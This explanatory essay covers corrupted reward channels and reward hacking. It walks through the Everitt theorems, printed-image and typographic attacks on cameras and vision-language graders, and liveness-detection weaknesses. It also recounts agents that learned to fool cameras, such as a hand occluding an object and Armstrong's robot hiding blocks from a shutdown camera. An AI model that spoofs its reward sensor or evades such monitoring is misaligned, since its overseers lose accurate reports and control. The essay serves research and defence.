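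"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In the model, the shower is a state whose corruption function always returns 1. The same notation covers a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race, although no equipment had failed there and the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. The model is general because it leaves out the cause of the error, so it includes no details about lenses or paper that might help someone design a reward camera.

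The model also makes the agent's problem easier by assuming that the agent always knows which state it is in, so only the reward can be false. A camera like the one in Physical Atari supplies both the agent's view and its reward, so paper in front of it would falsify both. Everitt and colleagues list false information about the state and corruption that changes over time as open questions.

### Ten steps in three states

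Suppose a robot at a workbench can be in one of three states. At each step, it can stay in its current state or move to either of the others.

| State | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Half done | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper before the lens | 0 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues compare policies by their *regret*, which is the highest expected total of true reward that any policy could achieve, minus the expected total for the policy being judged. That best policy is chosen with knowledge of all the true rewards from the start. The calculation does not use observed reward.

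Under the best policy here, the robot stays in "task done" and collects 0.8 × 10 = 8 over ten steps, counting the reward for the state it occupies at each step.

| Policy | Observed total | True total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in "task done" | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Stay in "half done" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Keep the paper before the lens | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Five steps in "task done", then five with the paper | 9 | 4 | 4 |
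| Pick a state at random at each step (average) | 7.3 | 4 | 4 |

Three of these policies have the same regret, although their observed totals range from 4 to 9. An owner who saw only the reward log would think the paper policy was the best of the five, when it is the worst. The robot that picks states at random also serves its owners better than the one that maximises its observed reward.

The reading in the third state is as wrong as it could be, but even with a smaller error, some changes of policy raise the observed reward and lower the true one. Suppose the paper has 0.2 written on it instead of 1. A robot that maximises observed reward now stays in "task done", as its owners want. But a robot that switches from staying in "half done" to spending four steps in "task done" and six with the paper raises its observed total from 4 to 3.2 + 1.2 = 4.4, while its true total falls from 4 to 3.2.

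Researchers call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if such a change exists. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is nearly unavoidable when an agent may mix its behaviour freely, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem. If the set of available policies is rich enough, two reward functions that each prefer some policies to others can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. A second, more encouraging theorem is that for most finite lists of policies, some imperfect substitute for the true reward is unhackable. But unhackability is a strict standard, and the 0.2 paper fails it even though it would do no harm to the owners of a robot that maximises well.

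### The mirror world

The agent in the workbench example sees states and readings but never the column of true rewards. It may also know in advance which kinds of world are possible. Everitt and colleagues represent this knowledge as a class of possible worlds, each with its own transitions, true rewards and corruption function. A policy's *worst-case regret* is its highest regret in any world of the class.

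The first result concerns an agent that knows nothing about the corruption. The agent could face any possible true reward function and any possible corruption function, with rewards on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1. Every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the highest worst-case regret of any policy. This is a "No Free Lunch" theorem, named after a family of results showing that no learning method beats the others without some assumption about the problem.

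The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the readings stay the same.

| State | True reward in the original | True reward in the mirror | Reading in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Half done | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Paper before the lens | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the mirror world, a finished task is almost worthless, and the best thing the robot can do for its owners is hold up the printed image. A person would dismiss this world at once, but the class includes it because the class contains every combination of true rewards and corruption.

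A policy chooses actions based on past states, actions and readings. All of these look the same in the two worlds, so the agent behaves the same way in both. The two true rewards for any state add up to 1, so if the agent's expected total true reward over t steps is G in the original world, it is t − G in the mirror world.

Let M be the largest true total that any policy can expect in the original world, and m the smallest. The policy that does worst in the original does best in the mirror, where it collects t − m. The agent's regret is therefore M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. Adding the two gives

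(M − G) + (G − m) = M − m.

The agent's own total, G, cancels out, so the two regrets add up to M − m for every policy. At least one of them must therefore be half of M − m or more. M − m is the greatest regret possible in the original world, since it is the gap between the best policy and the worst. To finish the proof, we choose the world in the class with the largest gap as the original.

In the example, M is 8 and m is 0. A robot that stays in "task done" has regret 0 in the original and 8 in the mirror, while the paper policy has regret 8 in the original and 0 in the mirror. Staying in "half done" or picking at random gives regret 4 in both, and no policy can get below 4 in both.

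The class also contains worlds in which one state is worth 1 and another 0. The greatest possible regret over ten steps is then 10, so by the theorem every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 5. With three freely reachable states, the actual limit is higher. For any fixed set of readings, there is some state where the robot spends, on average, at most a third of its time. The class includes a world with those readings in which only that state is worth anything, so the robot can expect at most 3.3 and has a regret of at least 6.7. Picking states at random never gives an expected regret above 6.7, so no policy can guarantee a lower one. Everitt and colleagues likewise conclude that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one.

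### A display that may be a printout

An agent faces a display that shows a reward of 1 at each step, but the display might be a printout. The agent can instead do work elsewhere that reliably earns 0.5 per step. If it trusts the display for ten steps, its regret is 0 if the display is real and 5 if it is a printout, because it could have earned 5 by working. If it works instead, its regret is 0 if the display is a printout and 5 if it is real, because it earns 5 when it could have earned 10. Choosing between the two by a coin toss at the start gives an expected regret of 2.5 in either case.

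Watching the display for longer does not help, because the reading would be the same at every step under both possibilities. Distrusting high readings is no safer than trusting them, since an agent that avoided them all would also avoid every real success. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that if the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, then as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes might be the false one and the reward for the shower correct.

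*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small simulated garden with the same difficulty. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them and gets reward for the number that look watered. If it steps onto a certain square, a bucket covers its head and makes every tomato look watered while the real ones dry out. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that this square isn't a clever solution, such as a sprinkler switch. The agent can't know this if reward is its only information.

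Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the garden. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not state the aim or explain what earned reward. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward and 3.4 in true reward, out of a possible true reward of about 15. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3 scored 5.0 on both. Because the models weren't told what earned reward, the gap between GPT-5-mini's scores may come partly from it reaching the bucket square by chance.

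A second test by Çağatan and Zhao is more relevant to the theorem. In a boat race where an agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile, the same version of Qwen3 averaged −9 in true reward. When the researchers told it that the aim was to complete laps, so that it did not have to infer this from a reward, its average rose to 22, out of roughly 45. A different version of Qwen3, which reasons at length before it acts, reached about 48 with no description of the task. Çağatan and Zhao think capable models can work out the task from the layout of the grid. If so, the model used its own assumptions about what race tracks are for, and the No Free Lunch theorem leaves out such assumptions.

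A preference for simple explanations may not be enough to rule out the mirror world. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a related problem where it is not enough. An agent tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. Someone who always makes tea may like tea and be good at getting it, but the same behaviour also fits a person who hates tea and always picks the worst action by their own standard. The second description is only slightly longer than the first, because it reverses the person's wishes and competence and changes nothing else. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that simplicity cannot reliably separate the two.

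The mirror world also reverses both the true rewards and the sensor, so its description need not be much longer than the original's. But the reward case seems easier in practice, because designers usually know that their camera reads correctly in most situations. An agent that starts with this knowledge can discard the mirror world, in which the sensor is wrong about "task done" and "half done" and right only about the paper.

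### An agent built to pursue the true reward

Everitt and colleagues next gave the agent this kind of knowledge. They assumed that some states are safe, meaning that the reading there is always correct, as it might be in a laboratory that the designers have carefully checked. The other states are risky, and the agent knows an upper limit on how many of them can be corrupt. They considered assuming instead that readings are never off by more than a small amount, but none of their examples fits that assumption. The printed image doesn't fit it either, because it makes the reading off by 1.

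They then made the environment easy in three more ways. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never gets stuck after a mistake. It can stay in any state indefinitely, so it can keep collecting reward once it finds a good one. Good states are also common. For any level δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of at least 0.5.

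The third condition rules out worlds where only one state has any value and its observed reward is falsely 0. No agent could find the good state in such a world, so failure there would be little evidence about the quality of the agent's design. If an agent fails even when all these conditions hold, the difficulty of the environment does not explain the failure.

One agent in this environment maximises the observed reward it expects. Another maximises the *true* reward it expects and treats each reading only as evidence. It starts with a probability for each world in its class and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The owners of the magic box would want this second agent, because it does not value a 1 on a piece of paper in itself. It goes elsewhere if it concludes that a reading is probably false.

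The result, Theorem 16 in the paper, is that both can do almost as badly as possible. For n risky states, where n is at least 2, there is a class of worlds meeting all the conditions in which each agent's worst-case regret per step approaches

1 − 1/n

as time goes on. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

The proof needs only two corrupt states. Suppose the ten risky states give readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Once the agent has visited them all, it can learn nothing more, because each state always gives the same reading. It then settles in whichever state it expects to have the highest true reward. For many starting beliefs, that is the state with a reading of 1.

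Another world in the class has the same ten readings, but two of them are wrong. The state with reading 1 has a true reward of 0.1, and the state with reading 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The agent sees what it would see if every reading were right, so it makes the same choice and stays forever in the state with true reward 0.1. At every step it gets 0.9 less than it would in the state with true reward 1.

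A more suspicious agent might distrust the top reading and settle in the state that reads 0.7. It would then do badly in a different world, where the 0.7 is false and the state reading 0.1 is again worth 1. An agent that distrusted high readings enough to choose the lowest one would lose 0.9 per step even if every sensor worked. The proof covers all starting beliefs except unusual ones that never make the agent favour a single state.

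Staying in the safe states doesn't help the agent, because in the proof they all have the lowest true reward. Worst-case regret can be high even when a tiny proportion of states are corrupt. With a thousand risky states, only two of them corrupt, it is 0.999 per step.

A random policy does much better here. In the ten-state world the true rewards still range from 0.1 to 1, with two swapped, so an agent that picked a risky state at random at each step would average 0.55. The condition that good states are common guarantees at least this average in every world of the class. Everitt and colleagues base one of their remedies, quantilisation, on controlled randomness.

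The agent that pursues true reward still fails because it cannot tell which readings are false. It can learn a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it sees elsewhere can contradict a false reading there. *Decoupled feedback* removes this restriction by letting the agent learn about a state from other states.

### How far the worst case reaches

These theorems concern guarantees, and a policy with no guarantee may still work well most of the time. Suppose the agent has seen all ten readings and considers every pair of states equally likely to be the corrupt pair. The state with a reading of 1 then has an 80% chance of having a true reward of 1, and otherwise its true reward is at least 0.1. The expected true reward of going there is therefore at least 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 per step. If the agent's beliefs are reasonable, so is its choice, and the regret of 0.9 is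 due to bad luck.

People have long argued about how seriously to take No Free Lunch theorems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the classic ones treat complicated worlds as no less likely than simple ones, which conflicts with the experience that general learning works. The theorem about corrupt rewards doesn't depend on that assumption, because it requires only that the mirror world be possible and doesn't assign it a probability. The objection still applies to anyone who reads the theorem as a prediction of what will happen.

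*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) offers a more useful way to read such results. Many learning algorithms need both data and a model that expresses some prior bias, and we can fairly expect them to do well only relative to that model. For a reward camera, the model would describe how the reward channel can fail. The designers have to supply this model or give the agent other evidence from which to learn it.

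The calculation above also treats corruption as bad luck, in that the corrupt pair could be anywhere. A spoof such as a sheet of paper with a 1 on it is different, because anyone who can choose what to write, including the agent, has a reason to choose the highest number. Everitt and colleagues remark that in their examples the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if the faults were scattered at random. The top reading therefore deserves more suspicion than the rest. An agent could allow for this only if it knew something about how such readings come about.

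One false reading higher than every accurate one is enough to mislead an agent that maximises observed reward, even if the world isn't an unlucky one. Everitt and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid of 25 tiles, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. One tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A goal tile was worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. After a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, the agent was receiving an observed reward of 0.92 per step and a true reward of less than 0.01. It would have received over ten times as much true reward by standing on an empty tile. Adding three more goal tiles made no real difference. The grid is tiny and the researchers placed the false tile themselves, so the experiment shows what Q-learning does with a spoof it can reach, but not how often an agent would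 find one.

In a later model, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the expected result instead of the worst case. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assigns probabilities to environments and to true rewards, and calculates how well a very capable agent does on average when it maximises an imperfect substitute for the true reward. The baseline is a policy chosen with no information about the world or about what the designers want. A humanoid robot with such a policy would probably fall over, which is useless but does little damage. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the capable agent does worse than this baseline unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their wishes. It also finds that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount gives good results.

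The workbench shows the same pattern on a small scale, since random choice earns 4 and skilful maximisation earns nothing. However, the general result depends heavily on its conditions. In the settings it covers, nearly all possible outcomes are worth far less than the current world, so an agent steering hard towards a poorly chosen outcome will almost certainly make things worse. That may hold for an agent able to rearrange the world, but it is much less plausible for a robot arm at a bench.

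Other assumptions give more hopeful results. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, kept the model of Everitt and colleagues but assumed that true reward changes gradually between similar states, while false readings differ sharply from those around them. The designers specify a distance between every two states, and the true rewards of two states cannot differ by more than that distance. If two readings differ by more, at least one of them is false.

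When only one pair of states breaks the rule, either reading could be wrong, as when the paper reads 1 and a very similar state reads 0.4. But if the paper has five neighbours with correct readings, it conflicts with all five, while each of them conflicts only with the paper. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule and marks them as corrupt, starting with the worst, until no conflicts remain. It then gives each marked state the lowest reward consistent with the readings of the unmarked states.

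Mancuso and colleagues tried this on a grid where true reward fell steadily with distance from a goal. Two corners were worth 6 but falsely read 11, while the tiles beside them read 6 or 7. An ordinary agent went straight to a corner and earned a true total of 48. An agent using the new method earned 64, the best possible, but needed nearly twice as many training episodes as an agent that could see the true rewards. The method also worked on a second grid, where the best route passed through false readings.

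The same check might catch a robot whose reward jumps from 0.4 to 1 when it moves its arm a few centimetres. But the check depends on the designers choosing the right distances, and some legitimate rewards also jump, such as a display that changes from 0 to 1 when the last part of a job is finished. The check would also have trouble catching a robot that cheats gradually by holding up a 0.5, then a 0.6, and so on up to 1.

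## Why a printed image can pass for the real thing

In the formal model, a sheet of paper in front of the lens produces a reading of 1. Whether that happens with a real camera depends on how much of the difference between paper and display shows up in the picture, and on how much of that difference the reading program uses.

### What one picture leaves out

The simplest model of a camera is a dark box with a pinhole in one side. Light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through the hole and lands on a sensor behind it. An object of width W at distance Z therefore makes an image of width

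w = f × W / Z,

where f is the distance from the hole to the sensor. Suppose f is 4 mm. A display 20 cm wide and 2 m away makes an image 0.4 mm wide. So does a print 2 cm wide and 20 cm away, because each object is a tenth as wide as it is distant. If the print is on the same line of sight, it covers the display exactly.

A single picture gives only the ratio of an object's width to its distance from the camera. Finding the distance requires information from outside the picture, either the object's width or the distance itself.

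Real cameras do offer other clues. A lens collects light over an opening, so it blurs things that are far from the distance at which it is focused. With a 2 mm opening and focus at 2 m, each point on a print 20 cm away spreads into a spot equivalent to about 1.8 mm on the paper. That would ruin small text, but a single digit filling the 2 cm print would probably still be legible. Paper reflects room light, while most displays produce their own, so glare and shadows affect them differently. The print also has edges and needs something to hold it up. When the camera moves sideways, a nearby print shifts across the picture much more than a distant display would (parallax). A print also stays the same when the real display changes.

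Programs that read displays often don't use these clues. Designers make them insensitive to brightness and angle so that they read the same number in morning sun, at night, or from slightly to one side. Many programs also find the display, crop out its surroundings, including the edges of the paper and the hand holding it, and straighten what remains. A program that processes each picture separately also cannot use parallax or change over time.

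### Text readers and marker detectors

Designers build text readers and marker detectors to accept printed marks. If a sheet of paper has a 1 on it, a text reader should output "1", and a more accurate reader would only do so more reliably. The mistake is assuming that the 1 comes from the display.

The patterns in a well-designed set of markers differ enough from one another, and from ordinary textures, that a detector seldom finds a marker where there is none. This helps prevent accidental detections, but it doesn't stop a detector from accepting a printed copy of a marker, which has the same pattern.

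### Written labels and image classifiers

Other reading programs are supposed to evaluate the scene itself, such as whether a cup is on the shelf. A written label often affects their output even though it should be irrelevant.

The classic example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Its developers trained two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that the networks turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with several descriptions and picks the closest match. Many pictures on the web contain words, and CLIP learned to read them. Alec Radford, who developed the model, noticed this and suggested trying to mislead it with text, according to the contributors' notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021).

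The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* recounts that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. This happened partly because individual units of the network respond to an idea in any form. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so dollar signs on a picture of a dog could make CLIP label it a piggy bank. The apple attack needed "no more technology than pen and paper". Some of these errors seem to disappear when the possible answers include "an apple with a note saying iPod", so the choice of answers is part of the problem.

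Later measurements show that the weakness is common, not peculiar to CLIP as OpenAI reportedly thought. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, then digitally covered the writing to make a clean version of each picture. Models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Across 99 image-text models of CLIP's general type, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The researchers also tested larger models that answer questions about pictures.

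| Model | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
|---|---|---|
| An original OpenAI CLIP model | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The old CLIP model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers, so it usually chose the label on the note over the correct one. Larger notes misled models more. The best models in the table largely avoided this error, at least when identifying objects.

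Questions about events are harder. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, added false captions to videos and asked multiple-choice questions about the events shown. On three sets of videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73%, 60% and 62% correctly despite the captions. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large Chinese model, scored 50%, 43% and 27%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Judging whether a robot has finished a job is more like this task than like naming an apple, so the results for objects may be too encouraging.

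The same researchers improved a much smaller Qwen model by processing the text and the rest of the scene separately and looking for conflicts between them. Its accuracy on videos with false captions rose from 28% to 77% in one set, but only from 28% to 43% in another.

Text written on an image can also raise its score. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, grade how well generated images matched the instructions used to create them. Developers already use such grades as rewards when they train image generators. Writing the instruction across the image raised GPT-4.1's average grades by 4% to 7%, depending on the subject. It raised GPT-4o's by up to 44% and more than doubled some of the averages from an older open model. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes reduced the increase only from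 5.8% to 5.3%.

*QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, notes that text in an image can also act as an instruction and replace the task a model was given. A model asked to grade a workbench might then follow instructions printed on a sheet of paper instead of those from its operators.

Asking a second model whether the picture is authentic may not solve this. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested models that judge whether a picture is real or AI-generated. Misleading text changed their verdicts roughly 32% to 41% of the time, depending on its position. For pictures the models had misjudged, adding text that supported the correct answer corrected up to 74% of one model's errors and 61% of another's, depending on the wording, compared with 38% and 15% for random text. The models were therefore using the meaning of the words as evidence of whether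 a picture was real.

A robot can retain such a mistake after it stops seeing the image. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested a robot in a simulated home containing stickers that named the object it was supposed to fetch. The robot chose the wrong object in 67.8% of 59 trials. It had stored the false label in its map of the room, and the label stayed there after the sticker was out of view. The researchers had added CLIP to the robot because they expected its original detector, which doesn't match pictures and text in the same way, to be unaffected. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens after a misreading than of how often household robots would make one.

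### Photographs held up to face recognition

Face recognition offers the best measurements of how well software distinguishes a picture from the real thing. Someone can try to get into another person's account by holding that person's photograph up to the camera. The international standard calls this a *presentation attack*, which means presenting an object or a human feature to a biometric sensor "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy". Software that checks for these attacks is often called liveness detection.

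Evaluators measure two error rates. The attack miss rate (APCER in the standard) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine, and the false alarm rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 detection algorithms from 45 developers on stored images, with each algorithm's threshold set to falsely reject 1% of genuine images (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). Four algorithms missed no impersonations that used a printed photograph or a tablet screen, but the frame of the photograph and the hands holding it were usually visible. When NIST cropped these out of the same images, every algorithm made more errors, and the lowest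 miss rate rose to 0.5%. In the related task of detecting people who were trying not to be recognised, the lowest miss rate rose from 0.9% to 6%.

This matters for reward cameras because many reading programs crop the picture before reading it. A separate check should look at the whole picture, including whatever surrounds the display.

Those figures are also for the best algorithms against a familiar attack. For one type of impersonation that NIST did not disclose, the best algorithm missed 13%. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports similar results from a later test by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which the median system missed 2% of screen and printout attacks and one missed 88%.

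The department ran another test in 2025, which Biometric Update covered in *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Only one of twelve passive systems, which check a picture without any action from the user, met the required miss rate. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of six active systems, which require an action such as turning the head, met it. One of these missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

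Lighting can greatly change the false alarm rate. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial detectors on genuine volunteers. Seven kept false alarms below 3% on all three phones in office light, but only one did so in near darkness. Their statistical model predicts that a false alarm rate of 1.4% in office light would rise to 5.4% in the dark. On one phone, one product went from rejecting almost nobody to rejecting 66% of people.

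Displays may well be harder than faces to distinguish from printed copies, because a face has depth and moves, while a display is flat and may correctly show the same number for hours. Identity cards are also flat, and software does badly at telling genuine cards from fraudulent ones. Only one of seven products met the security target in 2025 tests, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The fraudulent cards were not necessarily printed copies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

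### Depth, viewpoint and motion

Additional hardware can capture some of the information that a single picture lacks. NIST's evaluation didn't include methods that use such hardware, so its error rates don't apply to them.

Some depth sensors time how long a pulse of light takes to return. The round trip takes about 13 billionths of a second for a display 2 m away and about 1.3 billionths for a print 20 cm away. The sensor can therefore rule out a small print near the lens, which is closer than the display should be, but not a full-size print fixed to the display itself, which has the right size, distance and flatness.

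A second camera also provides information about distance. If it is 5 cm to one side of the first, an object's position in the two images differs by f × 5 cm / Z, where f is the focal length and Z is the object's distance from the cameras. With a focal length of 4 mm, the difference is 0.1 mm for the display and 1 mm for the print. In this example the second camera can also see past the print to the display, so the readings from the two cameras may differ. A full-size print placed on the display would fool both cameras, and an agent that can reach both could interfere with them.

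Moving one camera gives the same kind of evidence, as long as the scene stays still. A different check, watching for changes over time, can expose a still photograph, and NIST found that many algorithms made fewer errors with video than with single images. But a screen playing a recording also changes, and a real display may stay the same.

### Challenges and signed readings

The owners can prompt a change in what the camera sees instead of waiting for one. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes identity apps that ask the user to perform a facial action, or that change the colour of the phone's screen and look for the effect on the face. Similarly, the owners could send a display a random code to show beside its score within a fraction of a second. With 10,000 possible codes, a fixed print has one chance in 10,000 of matching, and one in 100 million of matching twice in a row.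 The changing marker in Physical Atari doesn't provide this protection, because it follows a fixed cycle.

A random code rules out old photographs and recordings, but shows only that a live display is somewhere in view. Paper that covers the score and leaves the code visible would pass. So would a second screen that relayed the code quickly enough and showed a different score. To prevent this, the display has to calculate the code from both the challenge and the score, using a secret key. Anyone who altered the score would then need a new code, which they couldn't calculate without the key.

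Once the display can do that calculation, the camera is hardly needed. The display can send its reading by wire, so paper in front of a lens has no effect. It can sign each message with a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the receiving computer can check. If each message also includes a counter, the computer can reject old messages that are sent again.

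A signature protects a reading only after the device signs it. If the thermometer in the cold room signed its readings, it would also sign the false temperature produced by the lamp. If the camera signs the image, rather than the display signing the reading, the signature can expose what NIST calls an injection attack, in which software replaces the camera's image with another. But the camera would also sign a genuine photo of a printed image. An agent with access to the learning computer could also change the number after the computer has checked it.

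Signed readings work well for the magic box and the Atari score, where a machine already stores the number. They help much less when the goal is a tidy room or a finished piece of carpentry, because there is no such number to send. Designers often use a camera because no other instrument measures what they want, and in those cases the best available checks are those that examine the scene itself.

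### An outsider and a learning agent

Most of these methods are meant to stop human attackers. An outsider who attacks a face recognition system knows its purpose, brings materials and wants a particular result. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* points out that people attacking an online identity check can try repeatedly in private at little cost.

A learning agent may have no such intention, so a robot that accidentally knocks a sheet of paper in front of its reward camera has not made a presentation attack by the standard's definition. But if the accident brings reward, training can make it more common. An agent can use only the actions and objects available to it, so a robot bolted to a bench with no paper nearby is safer than any miss rate suggests. However, an agent may also find something that no evaluator thought to test, such as an odd shadow or an arrangement of tools that the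 reading program scores highly.

A detector with a low miss rate can still fail against an agent that makes many attempts. If an agent tries 100 different spoofs, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The agent can then repeat the one that worked, so the detector may soon miss nearly all the spoofs it encounters. The official tests don't measure this because they use a fixed collection of attacks. If a rejected picture simply earns zero reward, every rejection also helps the agent learn what to avoid. Stopping the robot and calling a person after the first few rejections would leave the agent far fewer attempts.

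False alarms also matter, because the agent may be able to influence them. If a detector rejects genuine readings more often in dim light, an agent that controls a lamp can raise its observed reward by keeping the workbench bright, even when the light doesn't help with the job.

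## Experiments in which agents learned to fool a camera

An agent can learn to exploit a camera without knowing what a camera is, because training reinforces any accident that raises the reading. Suppose a robot usually gets a reading of 0.4, but one movement in a thousand accidentally puts something in front of the lens that gives a reading of 1, and each such accident makes that movement one and a half times as frequent. After 16 accidents, the movement makes up more than half of what the robot does. This takes about 3,000 movements, a third of them before the first accident. Anyone watching would see nothing unusual for a long time, and then a rapid change. The planning agent that tests its hypotheses with a sheet of paper may learn to fool the camera sooner, but an agent can also learn to do so by trial and error.

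### A robot hand in front of the object

The best-known case dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were training agents on tasks that people find easy to judge but hard to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method. The agent starts by acting at random, and a person periodically watches two video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. The system fits a reward function to these choices, trains the agent to maximise it, and then shows the person more pairs, mainly those where its prediction of the person's choice is least certain. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

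The learned reward function gives a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers add up to R_A for clip A and R_B for clip B, the method predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

If A's total is 2 and B's is 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73%. If people keep choosing B, training changes the function until B has the higher total.

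In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while evaluators watched from a single viewpoint. Instead of grasping the object, the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which can look like a grasp when seen from only one angle. Whenever an evaluator preferred such a clip, the learned reward for that position went up, and training made the position more common. The training process could not correct the mistake, because the evaluators' choices were the only evidence of what counted as a grasp.

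OpenAI describes this as a policy that tricks the evaluators, but the agent didn't need to know that anybody was watching. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge. The agent still learned from their choices. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) also blame the single viewpoint in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning. A second camera at the side would presumably have exposed the gap as well.

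OpenAI's account is only a few sentences long and doesn't give the number of false grasps before or after the change. It is good evidence that training can produce a misleading camera view that nobody planned, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Armstrong's block-pushing problem

Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015) describes a robot that benefits from misleading a camera. The robot is on a grid with six blocks and a hole in the bottom right corner, and its designers want one block in the hole. A camera in the bottom left corner points along the bottom row towards the hole, and a simple program switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block there.

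The robot can receive a single reward of 1, at the end. The equipment is slightly unreliable, so each block in the hole has a 99% chance of triggering the reward. One block therefore gives an expected reward of 0.99, and two give 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999. The second block adds 0.0099, the third adds 0.000099, and the sixth adds about a ten-billionth. Each step also carries a small penalty. If that penalty is 0.0001, the robot should take up to 98 extra steps to deliver a second block, but none to deliver a third.

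To deliver more than one block, the robot first pushes a block into the bottom row, where it hides the hole from the camera. It then delivers the others unseen and pushes the blocking one in last. A robot that understood the camera could plan this, but Armstrong points out that a robot with no model of its surroundings could also learn it "simply through trial and error".

The writer Gwern and a collaborator, FeepingCreature, built a working version that runs in a web browser. According to Gwern's *DQN agent in toy control problem*, the grid has five rows and seven columns. Each of its 35 squares can be empty or contain a block or the robot, which in theory gives 3³⁵, or about 50 million billion, combinations. A table listing the value of every action in every state would be far too large, so they used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates those values. The robot moves entirely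 at random at first, then gradually makes fewer random moves.

Cheating earns much more reward in this version than in Armstrong's original. Gwern lowered the chance of a reward from 0.99 to 0.8, because the higher figure greatly slowed learning. The robot also gets a separate chance of a reward for each block, so one block is worth 0.8 on average and all six are worth 4.8. In the original, all the extra blocks together added only 0.01.

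The robot seemed to learn to deliver a block within 3,000 actions, and to push a block into the bottom row first by 30,000. Gwern adds that it is hard to tell what the network has learned. Gwern's *AI Risk Demos* gives a different figure for the camera-blocking strategy, perhaps 100,000 trials. These figures are impressions from watching an animation, not measured success rates. They support Armstrong's claim that trial and error is enough, but they are not a reliable estimate of how long it takes.

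Armstrong later programmed a simpler version, small enough that the value of every action could be calculated exactly. Armstrong's *Toy model of the AI control problem* describes how the robot's behaviour depends on how many steps ahead it plans. At a depth of 3, the robot crashes itself to avoid the penalty for more steps. At 6, it delivers one box and the program switches it off, which is what the designers want. At 17, it blocks the camera and delivers two boxes, and at 20 it delivers them all. Testing the robot at a depth of 10 would not have revealed that it would block the camera at 17.

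### Camera Dropbox

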